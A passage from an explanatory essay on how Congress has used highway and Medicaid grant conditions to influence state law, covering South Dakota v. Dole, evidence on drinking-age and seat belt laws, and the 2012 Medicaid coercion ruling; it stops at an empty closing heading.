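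South Dakota let people aged 19 and over buy beer with up to 3.2% alcohol. It sued Secretary Dole in September 1984, two months after Reagan signed the law, and lost in the lower courts. Judge Fagg (1986), in *State of South Dakota v. Elizabeth H. Dole*, put the state's potential loss at about $4 million in 1987 and $8 million in 1988. He saw no conflict between state and federal law, because South Dakota could keep letting 19-year-olds buy beer without breaking any federal rule.

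The Supreme Court heard the case in April 1987. Several other states and the National Beer Wholesalers' Association supported South Dakota. One of the association's lawyers was John Roberts, who had earlier advised the White House on the speed limit penalty.

Most of the argument was about the Twenty-first Amendment, which prohibits bringing alcohol into a state in violation of its laws. South Dakota argued that the amendment gave states control over drinking ages, and that if Congress could not set a national drinking age directly, it could not use grants to set one. The federal government replied that the amendment let states restrict alcohol but gave them no right to permit sales that Congress wanted to prohibit.

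The U.S. Supreme Court avoided that dispute in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that Congress could use grants to encourage a higher drinking age even if it had no power to impose one. His opinion listed four limits on grant conditions and then considered a fifth, coercion.

The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts defer heavily to Congress on this point, and Rehnquist noted in a footnote that the Court had questioned whether judges could enforce the requirement at all. Congress had found that differing drinking ages encouraged young people to drink and drive, and the majority accepted the law as a reasonable response.

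Congress must also state the condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is accepting. This rule comes from Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981), a case about a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. A federal grant law included a "bill of rights" that gave such people a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court refused to hold Pennsylvania to it because Congress had not made clear that states took on this duty by accepting the money. It compared a grant to a contract, which binds only a party that knowingly accepts the terms. Section 158 easily met this standard because it specified which law a state had to change, by when, and how much money the state would otherwise lose.

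Relatedness was less settled. Rehnquist acknowledged that earlier cases had only suggested, "without significant elaboration", that a condition might be invalid if it was unrelated to the federal interest in the programme. He found that the drinking-age condition was directly related to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending, and South Dakota had not seriously argued otherwise.

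A grant condition also must not be barred by another part of the Constitution, and South Dakota argued that the Twenty-first Amendment barred this one. The state thought this limit stopped Congress from achieving indirectly what it could not do directly. Rehnquist read it more narrowly, as a rule against paying states to do something that would itself be unconstitutional. Congress could not, for example, offer a state money to inflict cruel and unusual punishment. But a state that raised its drinking age to 21 would violate nobody's constitutional rights.

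The remaining question was whether the condition was coercive. Rehnquist repeated the point from Steward Machine that temptation is not the same as compulsion. South Dakota had argued that the law's success in changing state drinking ages showed it was coercive, but he replied that a condition does not become unconstitutional because it works. The state stood to lose only 5% of certain highway grants, so he called its coercion argument "more rhetoric than fact".

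Rehnquist used the 5% figure, although the penalty was due to rise to 10% just over three months later. The higher figure would probably not have changed the result. In its 2012 Medicaid ruling, the Court said the money at stake in Dole was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget. Because the loss was so small, the justices had no reason to say how large a threat had to be to become coercive.

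### O'Connor's dissent and the dispute over relatedness

Justices William Brennan and Sandra Day O'Connor dissented separately. Brennan thought the Twenty-first Amendment reserved the drinking age to the states, so Congress could not use a grant to interfere with it. O'Connor was willing to assume that the amendment did not independently bar the condition, and she accepted the majority's list of limits. She objected mainly to how the majority applied the relatedness requirement.

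Dissenting in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), O'Connor agreed with the majority that a condition must be reasonably related to the purpose of the grant, which she took to be highway construction. She argued that Congress could require the roads it paid for to be safe, but that a state's drinking age had nothing to do with how the state spent construction money.

She then argued that the condition was a poor fit even if the purpose was road safety. A drinking age of 21 stopped teenagers from drinking even when they did not intend to drive, and it did nothing about older drunk drivers, who were a much larger part of the problem. She quoted a senator's statement that 84% of highway deaths involving alcohol occurred among people over 21.

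If such a loose connection were enough, O'Connor continued, Congress could regulate almost any part of a state's social, political or economic life by claiming some effect on travel. It might, for example, require a state to move its capital closer to an interstate highway. The federal government's lawyer had conceded that Congress could not require a state to adopt a single-chamber legislature as a condition of a grant.

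To draw a firmer line, O'Connor adopted a rule proposed by the National Conference of State Legislatures, under which a grant condition may only specify how a state spends the money. Anything more is regulation, and Congress needs another constitutional power to impose it. She believed that the Twenty-first Amendment barred Congress from using its commerce power to set drinking ages, so she concluded that section 158 was invalid.

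The majority described the grant's purpose more broadly, as safe interstate travel, and reasoned that Congress therefore had an interest in anything that made such travel dangerous. The presidential commission had found that young people were commuting to states with lower drinking ages, and a uniform age addressed that problem directly. The majority declined to decide whether a condition had to relate directly to the purpose of the spending, because South Dakota had not asked for such a rule and the condition would have satisfied it anyway. O'Connor thought the majority made too much of a supposed concession. In her reading, the state's lawyer had said only that he was not prepared to argue the question.

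The border problem is good evidence of a federal interest, but it supports a uniform drinking age more than an age of 21. Teenagers would also have had no reason to cross a border to drink if every state had chosen 18. Congress needed separate evidence that setting the age at 21 would save lives.

Under O'Connor's rule, the validity of many conditions would depend on whether Congress could regulate the subject directly, which can be as hard to decide as relatedness. The rule would still have allowed some crossover conditions, because O'Connor was ready to uphold a condition if Congress could have imposed the same requirement under its broad power over commerce.

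In her 1992 majority opinion in New York v. United States, O'Connor wrote that conditions must "bear some relationship" to the purpose of the spending, since Congress could otherwise use grants to escape the Constitution's limits on its power. This wording is closer to Rehnquist's loose requirement in Dole than to the strict rule in her dissent.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* describes the ruling as a seemingly easy way for Congress to get around limits on its power to regulate states. In a 1995 *Columbia Law Review* article, the law professor Lynn Baker proposed that courts presume a condition invalid if Congress could not impose it directly, unless the money simply reimbursed a state for the activity the grant was meant to support. Erwin Chemerinsky's *Protecting the Spending Power* (2001) opposed new judicial limits on conditional grants.

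Defenders of Dole can fairly say that a state remains free to refuse the condition, as South Dakota did until 1988. Critics can answer that states face different choices. In 1984, the 23 states that already had a drinking age of 21 could support the penalty at no cost, while the other 27 had to raise their drinking age or lose money.

### Evidence on traffic deaths

When Reagan signed the bill, he said that raising the drinking age had reduced teenage driving deaths by 26% in New Jersey, 23% in Illinois and 31% in Michigan. Most later estimates were far lower. Grant examined how Congress had used the evidence. The research received funding from Choose Responsibility, a group that wanted to reopen the debate over the drinking age.

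Supporters and opponents of the federal bill each chose the figures that suited them. Alexander Wagenaar had studied Michigan crashes in the year after the state raised its drinking age from 18 to 21. Crashes in which police reported that a driver aged 18 to 20 had been drinking fell by 31%. Because such reports can be unreliable, Wagenaar also used an indirect measure of alcohol-related crashes, which fell by 18%. In Maine, which had raised its drinking age from 18 to 20, the indirect measure fell by 19%, but police-reported drinking crashes rose slightly. Supporters cited the 31% fall in Michigan, and opponents cited the rise in Maine.

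The estimate that members of Congress used most in debate, an average 28% reduction in deaths across nine states, came from a 1983 study by Williams and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. After the law passed, GAO's *Drinking-Age Laws* (1987) reviewed the research more systematically. Fourteen studies of fatal or injury crashes met reasonable standards, and Grant calculated that their estimates averaged a 13% reduction. DuMouchel, Williams and Zador got the same figure in 1987 from the first study to cover all 19 states that had raised their drinking ages from 1976 to 1982.

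Many early studies compared one state with a neighbour for only a year or two after the drinking age changed. Later researchers used many years of data from most or all states, so they could adjust for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. Grant found that their estimates of the reduction in deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds ranged from 3% to 11% and averaged 6% or 7%, compared with 28% in the estimate Congress heard most often.

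Miron and Tetelbaum asked whether the law worked equally well in states that Congress had pushed into adopting it. They extended the data from a 1999 study by Thomas Dee, which had found a reduction of at least 9%, to cover every state from 1976 to 2005. Their model allowed for each state's own trend in deaths and for factors such as income, unemployment, beer taxes, seat belt laws and miles driven. The table shows their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

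| States included | Estimated change in deaths at ages 18–20 | Approximate range |
|---|---:|---:|
| All states | −8% | −14% to −2% |
| All except Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey | −3.5% | −11% to +4% |
| States that moved to 21 in 1984 or later | −6% | −13% to +1% |
| States that moved to 21 after 1984 | −1% | −8% to +6% |

The national result depends heavily on four states that acted early, and the estimate for states that acted after 1984 is close to zero. Miron and Tetelbaum, at least one of whom also thought the federal law unconstitutional regardless of its effects, concluded that it had done little to save lives. But the range for the late states is wide enough to include a reduction of 8%, the same as the national estimate. The data therefore provide no clear evidence that the law worked in those states, but they don't show that it failed there either.

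In their year-by-year results, deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change in states that moved to 21 by 1983, but the reduction shrank to 5% within two years and was no longer statistically significant. In states that moved after 1984, deaths were about 10% higher one to two years after the change. It is hard to see why a higher drinking age would have caused an increase. Deaths in those states seem to have been rising beforehand, so the model may not have separated the law's effect from other causes.

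The larger effect in the early states has plausible explanations. Their legislators may have acted because voters were already worried about drunk driving, and police may have enforced the new age more seriously. If so, some of the fall in deaths may have come from changing attitudes and other measures. A law adopted to keep federal money might get less support. In 1988 a Virginia motor vehicle official told senators that some state safety officials avoided mentioning that a requirement was federal, for fear of causing resentment.

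A comparison between states can also miss the benefit Congress most wanted, which was fewer deaths among teenagers who crossed state lines to drink. When New York raised its age to 21 in December 1985, it may have saved the lives of some New Jersey teenagers who no longer drove there to drink. The model's estimate for New York's law would leave out those lives. Miron and Tetelbaum cite research by Lovenheim and Slemrod that found that a difference in drinking ages increased deaths when the place with the lower age was nearby. This supports the case for a uniform age and suggests that estimates for the late states may be too low.

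Carpenter and Dobkin compared people on either side of their 21st birthday, rather than comparing states, and found that traffic deaths were 14% lower among those just under 21 than among those just over it. The sudden change is strong evidence that legal access to alcohol affects traffic deaths. But it does not measure the law's total effect, because people may drink most heavily when alcohol first becomes legal for them, as *Does the Minimum Drinking Age Reduce or Delay Traffic Mortality?* (2014) points out. If the drinking age were 18, a similar jump might occur at 18 instead.

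The law appears to have had only a modest effect on teenage drinking. In surveys of high school seniors, Miron and Tetelbaum found that a drinking age of 18 was associated with an increase of almost 4% in the share who drank and about 3% in the share who drank heavily. Part of these differences may have arisen because students were less willing to admit to drinking where it was illegal.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has estimated that the drinking age of 21 had saved almost 32,000 lives by 2017. Grant traced NHTSA's usual figure of a 13% reduction to an unpublished 1985 study of thirteen states that had raised their drinking ages early. If the 32,000 total uses that percentage, it is probably too high. Scaled to a 6% reduction, it would be roughly 14,000. It is much less certain how many of those lives the federal penalty saved, since some states would have raised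 their drinking ages without it.

### The 0.08% blood-alcohol limit

Congress later used highway money to press states to lower the blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Most states already made it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.10% or more, whether or not the driver showed signs of being drunk. In 1992 NHTSA recommended lowering the limit to 0.08%.

As with the drinking age, Congress started with a bonus. In 1998 it rejected a proposed penalty and offered $500 million over six years to states that adopted the lower limit. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Strong Drunk Driving Measure Dumped by Congressional Conferres* (1998) that Congress should set a national standard, as it had for the drinking age, and blamed lobbying by the beer and hospitality industries for the weaker measure.

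Fewer than 20 states had a 0.08% blood alcohol limit when Congress added a penalty in October 2000. States that did not adopt the limit within three years would lose 2% of certain highway funds in fiscal year 2004, 4% in 2005, 6% in 2006 and 8% from 2007. A state with $600 million a year in affected funds would lose $12 million in the first year and $48 million in the fourth, for a total of $120 million over the four years. A state could recover withheld money if it adopted the limit within four years of losing the funds. The penalty has been 6% since fiscal year 2012.

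This schedule gave states a reason to act before the losses became large, and because of the refund, a state that missed the first deadline could still gain by complying. Every state had passed a 0.08% law by the summer of 2004, less than a year after the penalty began. Minnesota's was the last to take effect, in August 2005.

The 0.08% limit probably had a smaller effect on deaths than supporters had predicted. Most of the evidence NHTSA presented in 1998 pointed to reductions of more than 10%. The GAO reviewed the research the following year and found that it did not conclusively show that 0.08% laws reduced alcohol-related crashes by themselves. It said NHTSA had overstated its case. Grant points out that only about 3% of traffic deaths involved drivers with blood-alcohol levels of 0.08% or 0.09%, the levels the change newly made illegal. A reduction of more than 10% would therefore have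 required many heavier drinkers to change their behaviour too.

That is possible, because publicity about a lower limit might persuade people to drink less before driving or not to drive. But the better studies found little sign of such a large response. By Grant's account, a 2001 study by Dee, which compared many states over time, found that lowering the limit from 0.10% to 0.08% reduced traffic deaths by about 3%. Work by Donald Freeman in 2007, after the penalty had led the remaining states to adopt the lower limit, suggested that even this estimate might be too high.

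## How states came to require seat belts

When Congress first tied highway money to seat belt laws in December 1991, 39 states already had a belt law in force. The federal government therefore did not force most states to require seat belts by threatening their highway money, although a common account says it did. It did use that threat for motorcycle helmet laws after 1966. The table shows how many states had belt laws for adults, using the starting dates in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Key Provisions of Safety Belt Use Laws*. Massachusetts and Nebraska count from their later laws because both had repealed earlier ones.

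| Date | Federal step | States with a belt law in force |
|---|---|---:|
| July 1984 | The Transportation Department issues its restraint rule | 0 |
| 1 April 1989 | The deadline in that rule passes | 31 |
| 18 December 1991 | Congress ties highway money to belt laws | 39 |
| 1 October 1993 | The first year that counts towards a penalty begins | 43 |
| 1 October 1994 | The first year that counts towards the full penalty begins | 47 |
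| End of 1995 | Congress has dropped the matching helmet requirement | 49 |

Almost two-thirds of the 49 laws took effect between the first two dates. Federal pressure in those years came from a rule for carmakers, which put no state money at risk.

### The 1984 restraint rule

By the early 1980s, a federal standard had long required seat belts in new cars, but only about one person in eight wore them. Safety regulators therefore wanted cars to have automatic restraints, either airbags or belts that move into place when the door closes, which protect people without requiring them to buckle up.

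NHTSA dropped a requirement for automatic restraints in October 1981 because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency could not find that these would save many lives. The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) the Supreme Court held that it was arbitrary. As NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) explains, all nine justices agreed that doubts about detachable belts did not justify abandoning the whole requirement. The agency should have considered requiring airbags, or belts that people could not detach. The ruling did not impose airbags, but the department now needed much better reasons to avoid them.

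Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, traced the eventual compromise to a task force under Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole. Albaum was an insurance executive and a former board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported the study. By this account, the task force liked belt laws because they would work at once in cars already on the road, while automatic restraints would spread only as people bought new cars. It was also encouraged that 47 states had recently made child seats compulsory.

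Seat belt laws were attractive because the department estimated that, if laws in every state raised belt use to 70%, they would prevent about 6,700 deaths a year. That was slightly more than the 6,200 it expected airbags alone to prevent once every car had them. If the laws raised belt use to only 40%, they would prevent about 3,200. The number of deaths prevented therefore depended heavily on whether states would pass strong laws and enforce them.

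The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 17 July 1984, the day President Reagan signed the drinking-age law. It required automatic restraints in 10% of new cars built from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988 and all from September 1989. Dole (1984), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, said the full requirement was "subject to only one condition": the department would cancel it if states with two-thirds of the US population passed belt laws by 1 April 1989.

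To count under the department's criteria, a state's law had to cover people in the outer front seats, set a penalty of at least $25 and allow only medical exemptions. It also had to let courts reduce the damages awarded to crash victims who had not worn a belt. The state had to run an education programme and evaluate the law's effects.

This was a regulatory bargain with no grant condition, made under the department's power to set safety standards for cars. A state without a belt law lost no federal money. If too few states passed laws, the cost fell on carmakers and their customers. A single state could not secure an exemption for cars sold within its borders, because the department had rejected that option as too burdensome for manufacturers. Only the national total mattered, and the 16 most populous states could reach the required level by themselves. In a 1995 letter to a lawyer in Florida,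 NHTSA confirmed that the rule had never required any state to pass a belt law.

### The carmakers' campaign and the laws that did not count

Carmakers now had a strong reason to care about state traffic law. The department estimated that airbags would cost no more than $320 a car in large volumes, and the manufacturers' estimates were far higher. Even the motorised belts that Ford planned to use added $150. Most manufacturers objected when the department first suggested linking restraint requirements to state laws, but once the rule was final, they founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for belt laws across the country.

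Estimates of the campaign's size come mainly from its critics. The National Motorists Association, which opposes compulsory belt use, put the industry's spending at $100 million. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that the chairman of General Motors was privately boasting of winning over states with two-thirds of the population within a year. Dole had announced a $40 million federal and private programme to promote belts and belt laws, but Congress authorised only about $7.5 million.

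Legislatures took up the subject quickly. Legislators introduced bills to require seat belt use in 47 of the 49 states that held legislative sessions in 1985, all except Idaho and Nevada, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. Some legislators resented the reason for these bills. In April 1985, one speaker in the Nebraska Legislature (1985) dismissed the talk of safety as insincere and said the aim was to spare carmakers the cost of new equipment. Nebraska passed a law but had repealed it by the end of 1986.

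Insurers and safety groups wanted people to wear belts, but each qualifying law brought the cancellation of the federal airbag rule closer. In October 1984, Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council, a private safety organisation, said the council would lobby for belt laws with wording that made clear they were not meant to overturn the rule. In practice, this meant writing laws that deliberately failed at least one of the department's criteria.

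New York, the first state to act, set a maximum fine of $50, whereas the federal rule required a minimum of $25. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing the damages of people who had not worn belts. Massachusetts required every car sold in the state to have automatic protection even if the federal requirement was cancelled. California adopted a similar clause and added what its drafters called a "poison pill", under which the belt law would lapse at once if the department counted it towards cancelling the federal requirement.

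Low fines and secondary enforcement also made belt laws easier to pass, so not every weak law was part of a strategy. Secondary enforcement lets police write a seat belt ticket only after stopping a car for something else. Albaum describes most of the laws as compromises between carmakers and supporters of automatic restraints. In 2000, 13 of the 31 states that had belt laws by the federal deadline still had fines below $25.

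State Farm went to court again, arguing that the department had in effect handed its regulatory power to the states. In September 1986, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the challenge was premature because the department had not cancelled anything. The judges noted that belt laws covering half the population apparently failed the criteria, and warned that they could review any attempt to count laws that only roughly complied.

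The department never made the finding that would have cancelled the rule. Defects in the belt laws explain this much better than a shortage of laws "of any sort" by April 1989, which NHTSA's 1995 letter gives as part of the reason. The shortage is hard to accept as a cause because the 31 states with laws in force held more than 80% of the population at the 1990 census. Automatic restraints became compulsory on schedule, and Congress later required airbags together with lap and shoulder belts, as the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use* shows. The carmakers' campaign therefore failed in its original purpose, but it left most Americans legally required to wear a belt.

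### Section 153: grants, then a transfer penalty

Congress tied highway money to seat belt laws in section 153 of Title 23, which became law on 18 December 1991. The section first offered grants to states that had both a universal motorcycle helmet law and a law requiring belts in front seats. Congress authorised up to $82 million over three years, but $65 million of that came out of existing road safety grants.

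The grants depended on belt and helmet use as well as legislation. Under the U.S. Code's *Use of safety belts and motorcycle helmets* (2024), a state could get a second year's grant only if at least 50% of people obeyed its belt law and at least 75% obeyed its helmet law. For a third year, the thresholds were 70% and 85%. The federal share of the programme's cost fell from 75% in the first year to 50% in the second and 25% in the third.

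The penalty depended only on whether a state had the laws. If a state lacked either law at any time in fiscal year 1994, the Secretary of Transportation would transfer 1.5% of the state's money under three highway programmes to the state's road safety grants the following year. The rate then rose to 3%, and since fiscal year 2012 it has been 2%. The federal government pays the full cost of projects that use the transferred money. The penalty was much gentler than the drinking-age penalty, which took money away from the state.

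Linking belt laws to helmet laws also weakened the incentive to pass belt laws. Many states had narrowed or repealed their helmet laws after 1976, and a state without a universal helmet law could not avoid the transfer by passing a belt law alone.

In June 1995 the Senate voted 52–45 against ending the penalties tied to seat belt and motorcycle helmet laws, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 271* (1995). That November, Congress dropped the helmet requirement but kept the one for belts, according to *Use of Safety Belts and Motorcycle Helmets; Compliance and Transfer-of-Funds Procedures* (1996), a joint rule by NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration, the two agencies that administer the penalty.

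The same 1995 act gave special terms to New Hampshire and Maine, the last two states without a belt law. Either could avoid the transfer by passing a law within 60 days. Otherwise it had to show belt use of at least 50% in fiscal years 1995 and 1996, and at least the national average after that. Maine's law took effect on 27 December 1995, a month before the deadline.

### How much each measure explains

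Section 153 can account for at most ten of the 49 state laws, and probably fewer. Delaware's law took effect two weeks after Congress acted, so its legislature had almost certainly passed it already. Massachusetts and Nebraska were returning to an earlier policy.

States also adopted belt laws when they faced no federal deadline. Between April 1989, when the restraint rule's deadline passed, and December 1991, laws took effect in eight states: South Carolina, Wyoming, Alaska, Mississippi, Oregon, Arizona, Arkansas and Rhode Island. These states had no highway money at stake, and carmakers could no longer use state belt laws to stop the airbag requirement. Laws took effect in about three states a year during this period, compared with two or three a year during the four years after section 153.

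Still, the 11 states without a law in 1991 were probably the most reluctant, and all but one had a law by the end of 1995. Some of the timing fits the penalty well. West Virginia's law took effect a month before the first penalty year began. Kentucky's and North Dakota's followed in July 1994, less than three months before the year that counted towards the 3% rate. Maine's response to its 60-day window is the clearest case of a state acting on a federal deadline.

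The penalty may have done more to keep belt laws in place than to create them. Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed theirs in 1986, when no federal penalty applied. No state has abandoned its law since section 153 took full effect. By contrast, after Congress removed the helmet penalty in 1976, more than half of the states with universal helmet laws soon repealed or narrowed them. Public support for belts could also explain the difference, but Congress has never lifted the belt penalty, so no comparable episode exists to test this explanation.

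There is stronger evidence that the 1984 rule led states to require seat belts. No state required adults to wear them when the department issued the rule, and 31 did by its deadline. Albaum concluded that Dole's decision was probably the greatest force in changing opinion about belt laws. The link was the carmakers, who had shown little interest in paying for a national campaign until the rule gave them a reason to.

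But other influences may also have led states to pass belt laws. New York had passed its law just before the final rule came out. The department cited surveys showing majority support for belt laws in Michigan, Delaware and Ohio, and the campaign against drunk driving had made road deaths a prominent issue. Because the rule applied to the whole country, there are no unaffected states to compare. It is reasonable to think that the rule brought many belt laws forward by several years, but nobody can say how many states would have passed one by 1995 without it.

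### Paying for belt use and stronger enforcement

With 49 laws in place, the federal government turned to getting people to obey them. A 1998 highway act created incentive grants under section 157 of Title 23, worth $500 million over fiscal years 1999 to 2003. According to FHWA's *Safety Incentive Grants for Use of Seat Belts*, a state qualified if its belt use had been above the national average for two years or had risen above its own previous best. The size of each grant depended on how much the federal government had saved in medical costs.

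These grants depended on a state's belt use rather than the wording of its law. A state could earn them through police campaigns, advertising or a tougher statute, and it could spend the money on almost any highway project. Tying the money to belt use avoided a weakness of the 55 mph speed limit condition, under which states kept the limit on paper but tolerated speeding. But states measured their own belt use, so the Transportation Department had to set rules for the surveys.

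National belt use rose from 69% in 1998 to 79% in 2003, according to *Safety Belts*, a report for Congress (Rothberg, 2004). It had risen slightly faster between 1994 and 1998, from 58% to 69%. The comparison is a little unfair to the grants, because each further gain means persuading more stubborn people, but the national trend alone cannot show that the grants worked.

Safety groups wanted states to adopt primary enforcement, which lets police stop a car solely for a seat belt violation. Twenty states had such laws in January 2004, about half of them passed since 1997. Opponents saw primary enforcement as government intrusion, and some feared that police would use it to target minority drivers. A Senate bill, S. 1993, proposed to withhold 2% and later 4% of certain highway funds from states that had neither a primary law nor 90% belt use.

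In 2005 Congress again chose a bonus, authorising $498 million over four years under Section 406. A state could receive a one-off grant equal to 475% of its 2003 road safety apportionment if it had passed a primary law since the end of 2002 or kept belt use at 85% or more for two years. States with older primary laws received only 200%.

By 2010 about 30 states had primary laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt. About ten had adopted them since early 2004, but about ten others had done so in the seven years before that, without such a large reward. The bonus probably helped persuade some legislatures, since it was generous and available only for a limited time. About 20 states still declined to pass primary laws, although accepting the bonus would have cost their budgets nothing.

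### What refusal has cost New Hampshire

New Hampshire is the only state that has never required adults to wear seat belts. The federal government set aside $2,207,651 of the state's highway money for fiscal year 2002 under the section 153 penalty, according to FHWA's *Revised Apportionment of Fiscal Year (FY) 2002 Minimum Guarantee Program Funds* (2001). That was 3% of about $74 million in affected funds, or less than $2 per resident.

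Under the special terms of 1995, New Hampshire could have kept the money for roads if its belt use had matched the national average, but in 2003 the state reported belt use of 49.6%, against 79% nationally. New Hampshire could still spend the transferred money on things like police patrols and campaigns to encourage belt use.

The possible transfer is still small. The clause remained in the U.S. Code in August 2026, at a rate of 2%. FHWA's *Computation of Apportionments Among States & Programs* lists about $237 million for New Hampshire in fiscal year 2026. A 2% transfer from the whole amount would be $4.7 million, but the maximum is lower because the penalty applies to only some programmes. The state has also passed up grants that required a belt law, including any it might have received under section 406.

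New Hampshire alone does not prove that the penalty was too weak to influence anyone, since its legislators may care more about this issue than others do. But other transfer penalties had similar results. In fiscal year 2002, 28 states faced transfers totalling $162 million, including $22.4 million for California, because their laws did not meet federal standards on open alcohol containers in cars or on repeat drunk drivers. Congress had introduced those requirements only in 1998, so some states may have been slow rather than unwilling. Even so, more than half the states were prepared to go at least a year with part of their road money redirected to safety.

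By contrast, the drinking-age condition carried a harsher penalty, and every state complied within four years, though differences in public support may partly explain this.

### Belt use and lives saved

Rothberg cites research showing that a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45%. In recent years NHTSA's national surveys have found that about 91% of people in front seats wear one, compared with the department's figure of 12.5% in 1984.

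Belt laws explain only part of that rise. New Hampshire's belt use had reached roughly 70% by the late 2010s without a belt law for adults, so car design, publicity and changing habits evidently matter too. In 2015, belt use was 91.2% in states with primary enforcement and 78.6% in the others, according to NHTSA's *Summary Vehicle Occupant Protection and Motorcycle Laws*. Some of that gap probably existed before the laws, since a strict law is easier to pass in a state where most people already wear belts.

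In a 2003 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and traffic deaths in each state before and after its seat belt law, using data from all states for 1983 to 1997 and allowing for national trends. A law with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and one with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. They then used the changes in belt use that followed new laws to estimate the effect on deaths, because people may also buckle up when roads become more dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are.

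Cohen and Einav found that higher belt use reduced traffic deaths, but by much less than NHTSA assumed. In 2003 the agency estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 270 lives a year. One likely reason is that people who respond to a law tend to be careful drivers. Those who still ride unbelted are more likely to speed, drink and crash, so early gains in belt use save fewer lives.

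Cohen and Einav also found no significant evidence that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose when belt use did. Such a rise would have supported an old objection to belt laws, that drivers who feel safer take more risks and endanger others.

Christopher Carpenter and Mark Stehr studied the effects of belt laws on teenagers in a 2008 article in the *Journal of Health Economics*, using surveys of high school students and crash records from 1991 to 2005. They estimated that the laws reduced traffic deaths in this age group by 8% and serious injuries in fatal crashes by 9%. The effects were larger for students who drank or rode with drinking drivers, which suggests that legislation can influence at least some high-risk people.

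The evidence on primary enforcement has become less clear with time. Charles Farmer and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared states that switched from secondary to primary enforcement with states that did not, and estimated in a 2005 article that the change reduced driver death rates by 7%. Sam Harper and Erin Strumpf studied later switches, using data from 2000 to 2014, and concluded that they no longer seemed to reduce deaths. By then most people already wore belts, and cars had become safer for those who did not, so a stricter law could prevent fewer deaths. The states that changed their laws because of the section 406 bonus were among those that switched later.

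## Limits set by the courts: Medicaid in 2012 and state tax cuts in 2021

For 25 years after South Dakota v. Dole, no federal court struck down a grant condition in a statute as coercive. Appeals courts rejected coercion claims over money for prisons, schools, welfare and transport. Some doubted that judges could apply a limit on coercion at all, as the Ninth Circuit had when Nevada challenged the speed limit. The Supreme Court applied the coercion limit on 28 June 2012, when it ruled in National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) v. Sebelius that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold their existing Medicaid money. In 2021 states challenged a condition on pandemic aid, and those that defeated it won because Congress had worded it too vaguely.

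### What the Affordable Care Act asked of states

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, relied on Medicaid to cover many more poor adults. States in the programme already had to cover certain low-income groups, including pregnant women, children, and elderly or disabled people. Other adults without children usually did not qualify. In 2012 only seven states and the District of Columbia gave them full benefits, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *A Guide to the Supreme Court’s Decision on the ACA’s Medicaid Expansion* (2012).

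From 2014, the act required every participating state to cover almost everyone under 65 with an income up to 138% of the federal poverty line, a limit of $15,415 a year for a single person in 2012. In most states, the federal government would pay the full cost of covering newly eligible people for three years, and its share would then fall gradually to 90%. It paid between 50% and 83% of the cost for people already covered.

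The offer was generous, but a state that refused it could lose far more than the new money. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could already withhold all or part of a state's Medicaid funds if the state broke the programme's rules, and the expansion became one of those rules. A state that declined to cover poor adults could therefore lose federal money for the children and disabled people it already covered. But the Secretary had never withheld a state's entire grant, and could impose a penalty only after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing.

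Florida and 25 other states sued. Thirteen states filed briefs supporting the expansion, and Iowa and Washington appeared on both sides because their governors and attorneys general disagreed. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the expansion. It pointed out that Congress had always reserved the right to change Medicaid, that states had nearly four years to prepare, and that the Secretary could choose a partial penalty.

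### Why seven justices found coercion

Seven justices disagreed with the appeals court, in two separate opinions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote one for himself and Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito reached the same conclusion in a joint dissent from the rest of the judgment.

Roberts began by comparing the amounts at stake. Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget over its drinking age. He called the threat to South Dakota "relatively mild encouragement", as the Court had in 1987, and the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head". He wrote that it did not matter that expansion would cost states little, because a robber who demands "your money or your life" is coercing the victim whether the victim is carrying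 one dollar or $500.

Roberts also objected to Congress using money for one programme to push states into another. He accepted that Congress may decide how states spend a grant, but he saw a threat to end "other significant independent grants" as a way of pressing states to change policy. The federal government argued that Congress had merely enlarged a single programme, Medicaid. But Roberts called the expansion "a shift in kind, not merely degree". The original programme served needy people who were disabled, blind, elderly or in families with dependent children, while the new one covered nearly all poor adults as part of a national plan for universal insurance. Congress had also given the new group its own funding rate and less comprehensive benefits.

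Finally, Roberts wrote that Congress could not surprise states with new conditions after they had joined Medicaid. The statute had always said that Congress could "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it, but he did not think this warned states of such a dramatic change.

The four joint dissenters put more weight on the size of Medicaid. They thought a state would struggle to replace the money by cutting other services or raising taxes, because its residents would still pay heavy federal taxes to support Medicaid in other states. Massachusetts had unsuccessfully made a similar complaint in 1923. The dissenters also noted that Congress had arranged no other insurance for people below the poverty line in states that refused, and concluded that Congress had not expected any state to have a real choice.

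### What a later challenge must show

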